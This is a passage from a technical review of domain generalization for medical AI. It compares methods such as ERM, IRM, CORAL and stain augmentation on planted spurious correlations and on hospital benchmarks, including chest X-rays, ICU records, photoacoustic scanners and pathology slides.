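| Eight X-ray findings | 0.862 | 0.857 (IRM) | 0.894 |
| Pneumonia on X-ray | 0.718 | 0.756 (CORAL) | 0.841 |

The intensive-care models performed no worse in the South, so that test cannot show whether any method handles a shift. The X-ray models did perform worse in Spain, but no method consistently recovered the lost performance. CORAL did best on pneumonia, though ERM's score there varied so much between repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.053) that the difference could be chance. On the eight findings, CORAL scored slightly below ERM, while IGA (0.794) and MLDG (0.803) scored clearly below it. Choosing settings on the NIH images did not change the results much, though GroupDRO then came first on the eight findings with 0.860, against 0.845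 for ERM.

A method with an adjustable penalty can always match ERM by setting the penalty close to zero, so a tie may only mean that the search chose a penalty that small. To check this, the researchers varied the penalty on the unmodified intensive-care data. Small penalties gave the best results in the South, and strong ones made the models significantly worse. Enforcing invariance therefore reduces performance when there is no shift to protect against.

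Training on the Spanish images alone (last column) beat every method on both X-ray tasks. For a hospital with its own labelled data, this result matters more than the comparison between methods. A model trained this way would learn Alicante's own spurious correlations, but this does little harm if only Alicante uses it.

### A misleading copy of the outcome

In their simplest planted shift, the researchers gave the intensive-care model an extra feature, a copy of the outcome that was sometimes wrong. The copy's error rate differed by 10 percentage points from one training region to the next, and in the South it was wrong for 90% of patients. In the strongest version, the error rates in the three training regions were 0%, 10% and 20%, so the copy predicted deaths better than all the clinical data together. In the weakest version, they were 40%, 50% and 60%, so the copy was nearly useless in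 the pooled data.

| Average error of the copy in training | ERM, settings chosen on training regions | Best other method | ERM, settings chosen on validation environment | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) | 0.678 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) | 0.697 | 0.757 (IGA) |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) | 0.865 | 0.868 (IRM) |

Without the copy, ERM has an AUROC of about 0.88 in the South. With the strongest version of the copy in the training data, every method fell below 0.5 when the researchers chose settings on the training regions, and the best method recovered less than a fifth of ERM's loss. A model that used only the copy would have an AUROC of 0.10 in the South, so ERM must still have been using some of the clinical data. The paper therefore slightly overstates ERM's reliance on the planted feature here by calling it complete.

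The middle row is perhaps more worrying for ordinary practice. With a 30% error rate, the copy alone has a training AUROC of only 0.70, well below that of the clinical data without it. ERM still lost almost 0.19 in the South because it used the copy, since even a weaker cue that adds information improves predictions as long as the test data resemble the training data.

How the researchers chose the settings mattered more than which method they used. With the strongest planted feature, choosing settings on the validation environment raised ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678, a gain about four times as large as the gap between ERM and the best alternative. ERM has no invariance penalty to adjust, so the gain probably came from the learning rate and a better stopping point in training. But the researchers had designed this validation environment to help, by making the planted feature wrong for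 half the patients so that a model relying on it would score badly and not be chosen. A real developer would need data from a hospital where the shortcut fails, possibly without knowing what the shortcut is.

### More varied environments

For the next planted shift, the researchers altered a real measurement by adding random noise to each patient's weight on admission. The noise had a positive average for patients who died and a negative average for those who survived. The size of these averages differed between the training regions, and their signs were reversed in the South.

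This let them test whether more varied training environments help. With a moderate average correlation, they doubled the spacing between the regions. ERM's AUROC rose from 0.388 to 0.556, and RVP's, the best at the wider spacing, rose from 0.418 to 0.655. At the wider spacing, the noise in one training region was unrelated to death, so a model that relied on it made more errors there. Variety therefore helped ERM nearly as much as it helped methods built to exploit differences between environments. When the average correlation was twice as strong, the same increase in spacing helped much less, and no method's AUROC exceeded 0.281 with settings chosen on the training regions.

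### Uneven sampling of men and women

The researchers created the last two shifts by leaving out patients. In the resulting Midwest data, 80% of the men and 5% of the women died. The imbalance was smaller in the West and Northeast and reversed in the South, where 10% of the men and 50% of the women died. The researchers hid the patient's sex from the model in one version and supplied it in the other.

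ERM's AUROC in the South was 0.766 with sex hidden and 0.652 with sex supplied. The best method in each case scored 0.782 and 0.657, again only slightly better than ERM. The correlation may not account for all of the fall from 0.879. If Midwestern men originally died at about the region's average rate of 9.4%, raising that to 80% means discarding about 97% of the male survivors, and a model trained on so few of them would be worse even without the correlation.

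The study also measured fairness by comparing the share of deaths the model predicted among men and women. With ERM, this share was 25 percentage points higher for men when sex was hidden and 53 points higher when it was supplied. Such a gap would matter a great deal in the South, where most of the deaths were now among women. A model that ignored the planted correlation should be both fairer and more accurate, but no method clearly improved on ERM on both measures. For example, with settings chosen on the validation environment, IGA reduced the gap from 19 points to 9, but its AUROC was 0.746, compared with 0.778 for ERM. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* points out that a random classifier is also perfectly fair, so a smaller gap is of little use if the model predicts badly.

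The X-ray version used smaller differences in pneumonia rates between men and women, and no difference in Spain. ERM scored 0.640 without sex as an input and 0.669 with it. Adding sex may have made less difference here because networks can already recognize it from a chest X-ray, as DeGrave and colleagues found.

### Fingerprints of individual machines

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether hospitals can safely pool data if they all use the same model of scanner. They studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer technology that sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound waves that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. Doctors hope to use it to detect peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply to the legs.

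The researchers examined four machines of the same model and found that each left its own traces in the images. One machine had four broken sensors out of 256, and in another every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The machines also differed in laser energy, electrical noise and the membrane that touches the skin. A five-step correction removed most of the visible traces, but a network could still distinguish two of the machines perfectly from images of patients' calves (AUROC 1.0). Given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, its AUROC was 0.98 with several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

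To find out whether a diagnostic network would exploit this, Bender and colleagues drew training sets of 96 people from a pool of patients and healthy volunteers at one German hospital. Half had the disease, and each of the two machines had imaged half. The researchers varied only how closely machine and disease went together, which they measured with the phi coefficient φ. With these equal numbers,

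φ = 2a − 1

where a is the share of people who fit the planted pattern, such as "patients on the second machine, healthy people on the first". At φ = 0 the machine carries no information about the disease, and at φ = 1 it reveals the answer.

The test set had 16 people for each combination of machine and health status. The researchers could use the results from these four groups to calculate the AUROC for any correlation between machine and health status in the test data, without collecting new images. The table shows the runs in which most of the patients were imaged on the second machine.

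| φ in training | People who fit the pattern | AUROC, same correlation in test | AUROC, no correlation | AUROC, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Developers normally test a model on data like its training data, and that score rises as the model gets worse at recognizing the disease. At φ = 0.5, the share of healthy people the network correctly cleared differed by 50 percentage points between the machines.

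The results at the weaker correlations are less certain. With only 64 people in the test set, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.74 runs from 0.61 to 0.85. When Bender and colleagues tied the disease to the first machine instead, the decline at φ = 0.5 was also smaller, from 0.86 with the same correlation to 0.64 with the correlation reversed. The overall pattern held in both directions, and a second kind of network, a transformer, gave similar results.

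The two machines were also different versions of the same model, one certified for sale in Europe and the other not, so machines of the same version might be harder to tell apart. The network was unusually likely to rely on the shortcut because it could identify the machine perfectly but could detect the disease only with an AUROC of about 0.77. Bender and colleagues expect weaker effects where the disease is easier to see or the machines are more alike.

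They argue that such correlations can arise in practice because clinics with different machines see different patients, or by chance in small datasets. Chance alone is probably a minor cause at this size, because in a random sample of n people with no true association, φ typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.10 for 96 people.

The model trained at φ = 0 did not treat the machines noticeably differently, although its early layers still contained a good deal of information about which machine had made the image. Because the training data was balanced, the model had no reason to use this information. This is some evidence that predictions can be safe even when the representation contains information about the environment, at least when the developer can balance the data.

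### Sex as a shortcut in the same technology

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025), planted a correlation between sex and the artery disease. In photoacoustic calf images of 147 people, one network could recognize sex with an AUROC of 0.75, about as well as another recognized the disease (0.79). The researchers then trained diagnostic networks on sets of 48 people in which the disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or present in every man and no woman.

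The network trained on the most extreme set scored 0.21 lower on balanced test data than on test data with the same imbalance as its training set. The corresponding drop in the study of machines was 0.50. The smaller drop makes sense because sex was much harder to recognize from the images, though the two studies also used different networks and people. Greater imbalance in training also generally widened the gap between the sexes in how often the networks missed the disease, to the disadvantage of women. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the study of machines because the test pool had 40 people and the confidence interval for recognizing sex, 0.52 to 0.94, almost includes chance.

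Knopp and colleagues also took the network trained on balanced data to detect the disease and replaced only its last layer with one trained to recognize sex. The modified network scored 0.74 at recognizing sex, nearly as high as the network trained for that purpose. As with the machines, balanced training left the unwanted information in the representation.

### Cues that networks ignore

A feature that correlates perfectly with the label does not always become a shortcut. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) used MRI scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients from one American hospital. The task was to decide whether a single slice of a scan contained a tumour. To plant a correlation, they took slices with a tumour only from patients with one property and slices without a tumour only from patients with another. They considered over 100 properties and reported results for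 five cues, of which four were recorded properties and the fifth was artificial, turning the image upside down. The table gives the accuracy of a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16).

| Planted cue | Accuracy on validation data with the same correlation | Accuracy on test data without it |
|---|---|---|
| None (smallest training set) | 71% and 75% | 77% and 79% |
| Type of surgery | 70% and 75% | 74% and 77% |
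| Menopause | 85% and 71% | 71% and 69% |
| Ethnicity | 85% and 81% | 72% and 71% |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99% and 99% | 52% and 55% |
| Image turned upside down | 100% and 100% | 52% and 52% |

The correlation was equally strong in every planted row, so the differences must come mainly from the cues. Type of surgery had almost no effect. Ethnicity and menopause lowered accuracy somewhat, but the networks still learned a good deal about tumours. They learned almost nothing besides the cue when it was the magnet or the flip. Won and colleagues repeated these last two experiments ten times with different patients and got about 100% in validation and 50% in testing each time.

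A person cannot see the difference between images from the weaker magnet (1.5 tesla) and the stronger one (3 tesla), but the magnet affects the whole image. The result therefore fits Hermann and colleagues' finding, from artificial shapes, that networks tend to rely on easily extracted cues. The planted cue was always right in the training data, so nothing there favoured learning to use the tumour instead. Reweighting could not have helped, because no tumour slices came from the stronger magnet.

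### Separating the disease from the nuisance

If some patients do break the pattern, and the developer has recorded the nuisance variable, several remedies are available. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared them at a known strength of correlation. Feature disentanglement splits the representation into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the nuisance. Each part has its own classifier, and training minimizes

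½(L₁ + L₂) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two classifiers' losses and D measures how strongly the parts depend on each other. The idea is that information about the nuisance will collect in z₂, where the disease classifier cannot use it.

The study tested three choices of D: distance correlation, mutual information and the MMD. Distance correlation compares how far apart patients are in z₁ with how far apart they are in z₂, and is zero only if the two parts are independent. Estimating mutual information requires an additional network. For comparison, the study included adversarial training to hide the nuisance, and rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations until all combinations are equally common.

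One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert X-rays, with sex as the nuisance. Another was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, on eye scans, with the nuisance being a filter that removed a narrow band of detail. In the training data, 95% of the images fitted the planted pattern, and in the reversed test data 95% went against it. The last column below shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the part of the representation meant for the disease (50% is chance).

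| Method | AUROC, X-rays, reversed | AUROC, eye scans, reversed | Sex recovered from z₁, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| MMD | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |

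(Adversarial training has a single representation, so its last figure refers to the whole of it.)

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone achieved nearly all of the possible improvement, even though the learned representation still contained much information about sex. Distance correlation helped little there without rebalancing. On the eye scans, adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98 and made the results more consistent between repetitions. Mutual information worked well alone, but training took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

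Müller and Berens suggest that the MMD did badly because it is sensitive to the distribution of the features. A simpler possible reason is that their penalty compares the distribution of z₁ with that of z₂, and two variables can have the same distribution without being independent. If z₁ and z₂ were exact copies, their distributions would match, yet each would contain all the information in the other. The result is therefore little evidence about the penalties of Veitch and colleagues and of Makar and colleagues, which use the MMD to compare groups of patients.

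The remedies helped less when the correlation was weaker. On the eye scans, they clearly beat ERM only when at least about 90% of the images fitted the pattern, but on the X-rays several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

Real datasets may contain several spurious features. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (*MIMM-X*, 2025) extended the mutual-information method to handle more than one and planted two correlations at once, each at 90%. In one task, the model had to tell younger from older adults on brain scans, and age group was correlated with both sex and the source study, one British and one German. In another, it had to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert X-rays, and the disease was correlated with both sex and age. In a third experiment, they planted only the correlation with sex and left age and other lung diseases as they were.

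| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Rebalancing | MIMM-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, reversed | 27.2% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| Brain scans, no correlation | 70.2% | 87.3% | 82.6% |
| X-rays, two planted, reversed | 42.6% | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| X-rays, two planted, no correlation | 64.0% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| X-rays, one planted, reversed | 57.4% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| X-rays, one planted, no correlation | 71.5% | 71.4% | 72.9% |

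MIMM-X scored highest on all three reversed sets, but it beat rebalancing by less than one percentage point on each. On the brain scans without a correlation, rebalancing scored almost 5 points higher. MIMM-X also depended on an extra rule that adjusts the weight of each task during training. Without that rule, its accuracy on the reversed brain scans was 54.0% or lower. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing more than tripled the size of their training set and so needs more computing. In Müller and Berens' experiments, however, rebalanced training on the X-rays took 2 minutes, while ordinary training took 6.

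### How planted shifts differ from real ones

These experiments establish cause and effect more firmly than comparisons between hospitals, but the shifts they create are often more extreme than those a model would encounter in use. On the unmodified X-ray data from Spain, ERM's AUROC on the eight findings was about 0.03 lower than that of a model trained there. The strongest planted feature in the intensive-care data reduced ERM's AUROC by 0.57. A method can recover much of a loss that large and still make no measurable difference to a loss of 0.03.

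Müller and Berens defend their 95% correlation by pointing to the early COVID-19 datasets, in which almost all the positive images came from one source. Zech and colleagues' pooled X-rays also have a strong correlation, but a less symmetrical one. With equal numbers of images from Mount Sinai and NIH, 97% of the pneumonia cases would come from Mount Sinai, but so would 40% of the images without pneumonia. The training data would therefore include many images without pneumonia from the hospital associated with it. Such counterexamples are rare when a researcher ties both classes to the nuisance at 95%.

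*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* offers several explanations for why some methods beat ERM on planted shifts but not on the unmodified X-rays. The planted correlations were strong and usually involved a single variable, whereas real ones are subtler and more entangled. The researchers could also choose how much the training environments varied, which a developer working with real hospitals cannot do.

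The disentanglement and rebalancing experiments are also limited because their training and test images mostly came from the same sources. Both sets of CheXpert X-rays came from Stanford, so a network that stopped relying on sex could instead rely on some other peculiarity of Stanford's images and still do well on the reversed test. Similarly, when DeGrave and colleagues cropped the text out of their COVID-19 X-rays, the networks did no better on images from elsewhere.

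## Benchmarks on hospitals and years left out of training

Benchmarks leave real hospitals or years out of training, without modifying the data, to test whether a method would predict better for a hospital's own patients than ordinary training would. Experiments with planted correlations can't show this. In the 2021 study of intensive-care records and chest X-rays, no method was consistently best on the unmodified data, and most other benchmarks have had similar results. A few recent studies report gains, and researchers disagree about whether results are usually so close because the methods are weak or because the benchmarks are badly chosen.

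### Leaving one environment out

With five hospitals, the usual design works as follows:

1. Set one hospital aside as the test hospital.
2. Train each method on the other four many times, varying settings such as the learning rate and the strength of the penalty.
3. Choose one of the resulting networks by a fixed rule.
4. Measure its performance at the test hospital.
5. Repeat with each of the other hospitals set aside, and average the five scores.

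The number of hospitals limits what we can conclude from the average. Half a million images from five hospitals still provide only five tests on a new hospital, and these tests are not independent, because any two of the training sets share three hospitals.

The method used to choose a model in step 3 can decide the result, as it did for IRM on the coloured digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that developers who use held-out patients from the training hospitals assume that the new hospital resembles those hospitals, while developers who leave out one training hospital at a time assume that all the hospitals come from a common population. Developers cannot test either assumption in advance.

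Their benchmark, DomainBed, required training 45,900 networks. The table gives average accuracy on six of DomainBed's seven image datasets, leaving out the coloured digits, where the shortcut was added deliberately.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 69.5% | 69.8% | 68.4% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 68.7% | 69.6% | 67.3% |
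| Held-out images from the test environment | 70.7% | 71.0% | 69.0% |

Changing the rule moved ERM's score by up to two points, while switching from ERM to CORAL gained less than one point. ERM also beat the best previously published average on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning. They note that other methods might improve with the same care.

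WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in December 2020, focused on shifts that occur in practice. One of its datasets, Camelyon17, contains small patches of lymph node slides from five Dutch medical centres, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. The researchers trained on three centres, used a fourth to choose settings and tested on the fifth, whose images looked most distinctive. ERM's accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the training centres and 70.3% at the fifth. GroupDRO scored 68.4% there, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%.

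Later work avoided most of this loss without any invariance penalty. Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, left out each of the five centres in turn, and ERM averaged 95.6%. The choice of test centre cannot explain much of the difference from WILDS, because the average score of all the methods varied by only 3.5 points between the easiest and hardest centres. The network in WILDS was trained from random weights. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues started from a network trained on everyday photographs, used four training centres instead of three and added simple augmentation. Together, these changes made far more difference than any of the penalties in WILDS.

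### Later years at the same hospital

In 2022, Lin Lawrence Guo, Lillian Sung and colleagues tested whether the methods help across years at a single hospital. They used intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the database Nestor and colleagues used. MIMIC-IV begins after the change of record system that Nestor's group studied, so the shift should be milder. Guo's group divided the patients into four groups by year, from 2008–2010 to 2017–2019, and predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator.

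They first trained ordinary networks on data from 2008–2010 alone and tested them on each later group. Sepsis prediction worsened most, and its AUROC fell by up to 0.090 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). About 11 of every 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019 had sepsis, and the 2008–2010 model missed one more of them than it would have in its own period.

They then trained on all years up to 2016 and tested on 2017–2019. The domain generalization methods did not produce more robust models than ERM trained on the same labelled years, and neither did domain adaptation methods, which also used unlabelled records from 2017–2019. This may be because three groups of years from one hospital differ too little for a method to learn which relations will change next.

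In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (2026), a study of X-rays of American veterans, the year of the examination also had an important effect on classification performance.

### Thirty methods on tumour slides

Zamanitajeddin and colleagues ran the largest clinical comparison described here, with 7,560 training runs of 30 methods on three tasks. Camelyon17 is the only one whose environments are hospitals. In MIDOG22, a network must distinguish dividing cells from cells that look similar, and the environments are five types of human and canine tumour. HISTOPANTUM is a new collection of 281,142 patches with and without tumour, and its environments are four human cancers.

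The researchers chose settings using held-out images from the training environments. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The table shows the two leading methods and several from earlier sections. Its last column comes from a second experiment that kept only 3% of the HISTOPANTUM images.

| Method | Camelyon17 | MIDOG22 | HISTOPANTUM | Average of the three | HISTOPANTUM, 3% of images |
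|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 92.0 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 87.4 |
| CORAL | 95.9 | 74.9 | 78.0 | 82.9 | 85.9 |
| ERM | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
| GroupDRO | 94.4 | 74.5 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| IRM | 94.7 | 72.9 | 78.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 91.5 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 84.4 |

ERM came 17th, but most methods were within a few points of one another. The two leading methods each add one thing to ordinary training. Stain augmentation separates each image into its dyes, changes their strength at random and recombines them, so that colour becomes an unreliable cue. The self-supervised version started from a network already trained on 19 million unlabelled patches of tumour slides.

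Those patches came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which is also the source of HISTOPANTUM. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining had therefore exposed the network to the kind of variation in the test images, and that its score of 91.7 can't be fairly compared with those of the other methods. On Camelyon17, which has no such overlap, pretraining gave no advantage with the full dataset, but it scored 93.2 against ERM's 85.8 when the researchers kept only 1% of the images. This is better evidence that pretraining helps when labelled images are scarce.

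Stain augmentation's lead also depends heavily on HISTOPANTUM. On the other two tasks, stain augmentation beat ERM by an average of one point, and self-supervised pretraining beat ERM by 0.6. Even on HISTOPANTUM, stain augmentation's lead of almost ten points disappeared when the researchers removed 97% of the images, because ERM's score rose from 77.6 to 87.3. Networks trained on the full dataset may have made many more passes over similar images and learned peculiarities of the three training cancers. The result is also consistent with Marty and colleagues' theory, in which enough data can favour a complicated rule that exploits the environments. The experiment did not test either explanation.

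Some invariance methods may have scored low partly because each method had only three random hyperparameter settings, compared with 20 in DomainBed. Three settings are less likely to include a suitable penalty when a method works only within a narrow range of penalties. IGA, which aligns gradients across environments, did not converge on any of the full datasets.

Another limitation is that a held-out hospital can share a scanner with a training hospital. Two of the Camelyon17 centres had their slides scanned on the same machine, so when one was the test centre, the training data still contained images from its scanner. Scores at these two centres were among the highest.

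### Studies that report gains

In the 2021 MIDOG challenge, teams built algorithms to find dividing cells in breast cancer slides from several scanners. *Domain Adversarial RetinaNet as a Reference Algorithm* (2021) describes the organizers' own entry, which used domain-adversarial training. The entry outperformed a strong baseline mainly on scanners absent from training and about matched it on familiar ones. Its F1 score was 0.718, and four of the 17 submitted algorithms beat it.

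Domain-adversarial training did slightly worse than ERM on MIDOG22, which is consistent with the theory of matching representations. The 2021 challenge used one tumour type and mainly varied the scanner. MIDOG22 also varied the tumour type, the species and the share of dividing cells, so matching representations would penalize correct predictions.

*AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a 2026 study in the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine* that compared six domain generalization methods on prostate MRI and mammograms. One task was to grade how aggressive prostate cancers were, using ProstateNet, a collection of scans from many centres. The best method, Fish, had an average AUROC of 0.678 on environments left out of training, compared with 0.613 for ordinary training, a statistically significant difference. Results were similar for classifying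 breast density, the proportion of dense tissue in a mammogram.

Fish rewards changes to the network that help in several environments at once. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the losses L₁ and L₂ at two hospitals, it aims to minimize

L₁ + L₂ − γ g₁·g₂

where γ sets the weight of the last term. The product g₁·g₂ is positive when a small step that lowers the loss at one hospital also lowers it at the other. The idea is close to that of IGA, which failed in the pathology benchmark, so a good result for one gradient method says little about the others.

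The gain of 0.065 is large for these benchmarks, but choosing the best of six methods after seeing their test scores tends to exaggerate its advantage. An AUROC of 0.678 is also too low for a doctor to rely on. Yesil reports that a gap remained between familiar and unfamiliar scanners, and concludes that hospitals still need to test such models locally. *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets* (2025) similarly notes that commercial mammography tools often needed local calibration after a change of equipment.

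Simple image processing can also beat more elaborate methods. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) adjusted the brightness values of the breast in each mammogram to match a reference, ignoring the black background, before classifying breast density. On two outside datasets, this did significantly better than MixStyle, which mixes the styles of different training images inside the network, and than methods that alter an image's frequencies.

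### A gain on hospital records

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, report one of the few gains on patient records. They combined two families of methods in a single objective:

L_sup + γ Σ ‖wₑ − wₑ′‖² − λ L_env

L_sup is the ordinary training loss. The middle term compares the best last layers for each pair of hospitals, wₑ and wₑ′, an approach similar in spirit to IRM. L_env is the environment classifier's loss, as in domain-adversarial training. The researchers trained on three hospital systems and tested on a fourth, predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and acute deterioration within 48 hours.

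| Model | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, held-out hospital | Calibration error, held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 0.865 | 0.819 | 0.055 |
| Pretraining on masked records | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.061 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 0.858 | 0.806 | 0.066 |
| Both invariance terms | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.039 |

The combined method recovered half of the 0.046 in AUROC that supervised training lost at the held-out hospital, and its predicted probabilities were also more accurate. Each term helped on its own. The AUROC was 0.834 with only the adversarial term and 0.831 with only the last-layer term.

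The description of the data has too little detail to support much confidence in these numbers. It omits the names of the hospital systems, the number of patients, the years of care and how common each outcome was. The results combine the three tasks into one score and have no confidence intervals. They also come from a single held-out hospital, whereas a full leave-one-out design would hold out each of the four in turn.

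The comparison with the baselines is fair in that all the models had the same architecture and about 40 million parameters. But none of the baselines is an established invariance method with its own tuning, such as CORAL or GroupDRO. Zhang and Li also don't explain how they chose γ and λ, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had asked for such an explanation with every new method. If the held-out hospital influenced the choice, the reported gain would be too high.

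The theory behind the method is also questionable. Zhang and Li's environment classifier does not receive the outcome, so the adversarial term encourages the representation to be independent of the hospital among all patients, rather than among patients with the same outcome, as they say it does. This penalizes accurate predictions when death rates differ between hospitals. They also assume that hospital practice affects the records but not the outcome. This is implausible for readmission, which depends partly on when a hospital discharges its patients, and for death, as the asthma example showed.

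A simple classifier identified the hospital from the new representation with 39.7% accuracy, compared with 72.1% after supervised training. With three equally large training hospitals, guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the new representation had lost most of the information about the hospital that a simple classifier could use, though a more powerful one might have found more.

### Two models tested outside their training data

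*Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments* (Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta, 2026) describes using models on data other than the data they were developed on. Single domain generalization is harder than the problem in the benchmarks because all the training data come from one environment, so a method cannot compare hospitals to learn what changes between them.

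One neural network used an electrocardiogram taken during exercise to predict whether a patient had a blocked coronary artery. Its developers trained it on 1,000 patients from 2010 and tested it on 200 others from that year and 92 from 2025. Staff at the Mayo Clinic checked the 2025 diagnoses and withheld them from the developers until the network had made its predictions.

| Model | Flagged patients with a blockage, 2010 | Flagged patients with a blockage, 2025 | Cleared patients without a blockage, 2010 | Cleared patients without a blockage, 2025 |
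|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.0% | 46.0% | 81.8% | 49.0% |
| Expert-guided, 5 leads, peak exercise | 91.2% | 75.0% | 93% | 76.0% |
| Expert-guided, all 12 leads, all exercise levels | 82.3% | 71.5% | 79% | 72.0% |

In 2025, 46% of the patients the ordinary network flagged had a blockage, compared with 51% of those it cleared, so its predictions were useless. A change in prevalence alone cannot explain this, because lower prevalence would make a flag less reliable but a clearance more reliable, and both became less reliable.

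Banerjee and colleagues attribute the failure to a change in which patients got the confirming test. Before 2012, doctors sent patients for an angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries) only if the electrocardiogram showed ST depression, a well-known sign. After that, they also sent patients without it. The 2010 data therefore contained no patients whose disease appeared only in subtler relations between the leads. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately, and much else may have changed over the 15 years.

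They tried to fix this by building expert knowledge into the model, for example by using only five leads that cardiologists selected. The version with all 12 leads did nearly as well in 2025 (last row of the table), so most of the gain over the ordinary network probably came from other differences between the models. The sample is small. If the best model flagged about half of the 92 patients, the 95% confidence interval around its 75% would run from roughly 62% to 88%.

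The other model used brain scans to locate where epileptic seizures begin. The researchers trained it at a children's hospital in Phoenix and tested it at the University of North Carolina, which had a different make of scanner and some adult patients, and then did the reverse. A network combined with expert rules was right for 28 of 31 patients in North Carolina and 39 of 52 in Phoenix. The best network without rules was right for 20 of 31 and 32 of 52. The rules alone were right for 26 of 31 and 26 of 52, so the accuracy of written rules can also vary between hospitals.

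Banerjee and colleagues conclude that current domain generalization methods are far from clinically useful. Their results from the two applications support a narrower claim, because the comparisons there were with ordinary networks. They tested the expert-guided approach against published single domain methods on a third task, grading diabetic eye disease, and it did better.

### Models that look equally good in training

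One explanation for the ties is underspecification, a problem that Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues described in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values. The networks' scores were close on ordinary test images but varied much more on images from a type of camera not used in training.

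Performance at a new hospital depends partly on chance, which can hide real differences between methods. In WILDS, the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy at the fifth Camelyon17 centre was 6.4 points over ten repetitions. With that much variation, we can't tell from the 1.9-point gap between ERM and GroupDRO which is better, although CORAL's deficit of almost 11 points relative to ERM is harder to attribute to chance.

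An invariance penalty is supposed to exclude some of the models that look equally good, but Rosenfeld et al. and Kamath et al. showed that many unwanted models can remain. More repetitions would make the benchmarks more precise, but a developer would still need further information to choose one model, such as a test on altered images or a recorded nuisance variable like the one Makar et al. used to reject settings.

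### Shifts in appearance

Invariance methods can do little if a model fails because the new images look different rather than because a correlation has changed, as in Camelyon17. Every centre in that dataset contributed equal numbers of patches with and without tumour, so knowing the centre does not help a network guess the label. The centres differ mainly in the colour and texture of the stain.

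*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) also suggests that differences in image appearance hurt performance. Networks almost always did worse on images from a different scanner than the one used in training, but the drop was largest for MRI and smallest for CT, whose machines produce more standardized images.

Augmentation suits this kind of shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features, because a network that sees the same tissue in many colours learns to ignore colour. On this view, stain augmentation is an invariance method in which a person chooses what the network should ignore, whereas the automatic methods infer this by comparing hospitals. The success of stain augmentation supports the general aim of ignoring spurious features, but is evidence against the automatic methods. It works only for differences that someone can identify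 and imitate, which excludes cues such as the unexplained ones to a patient's race.

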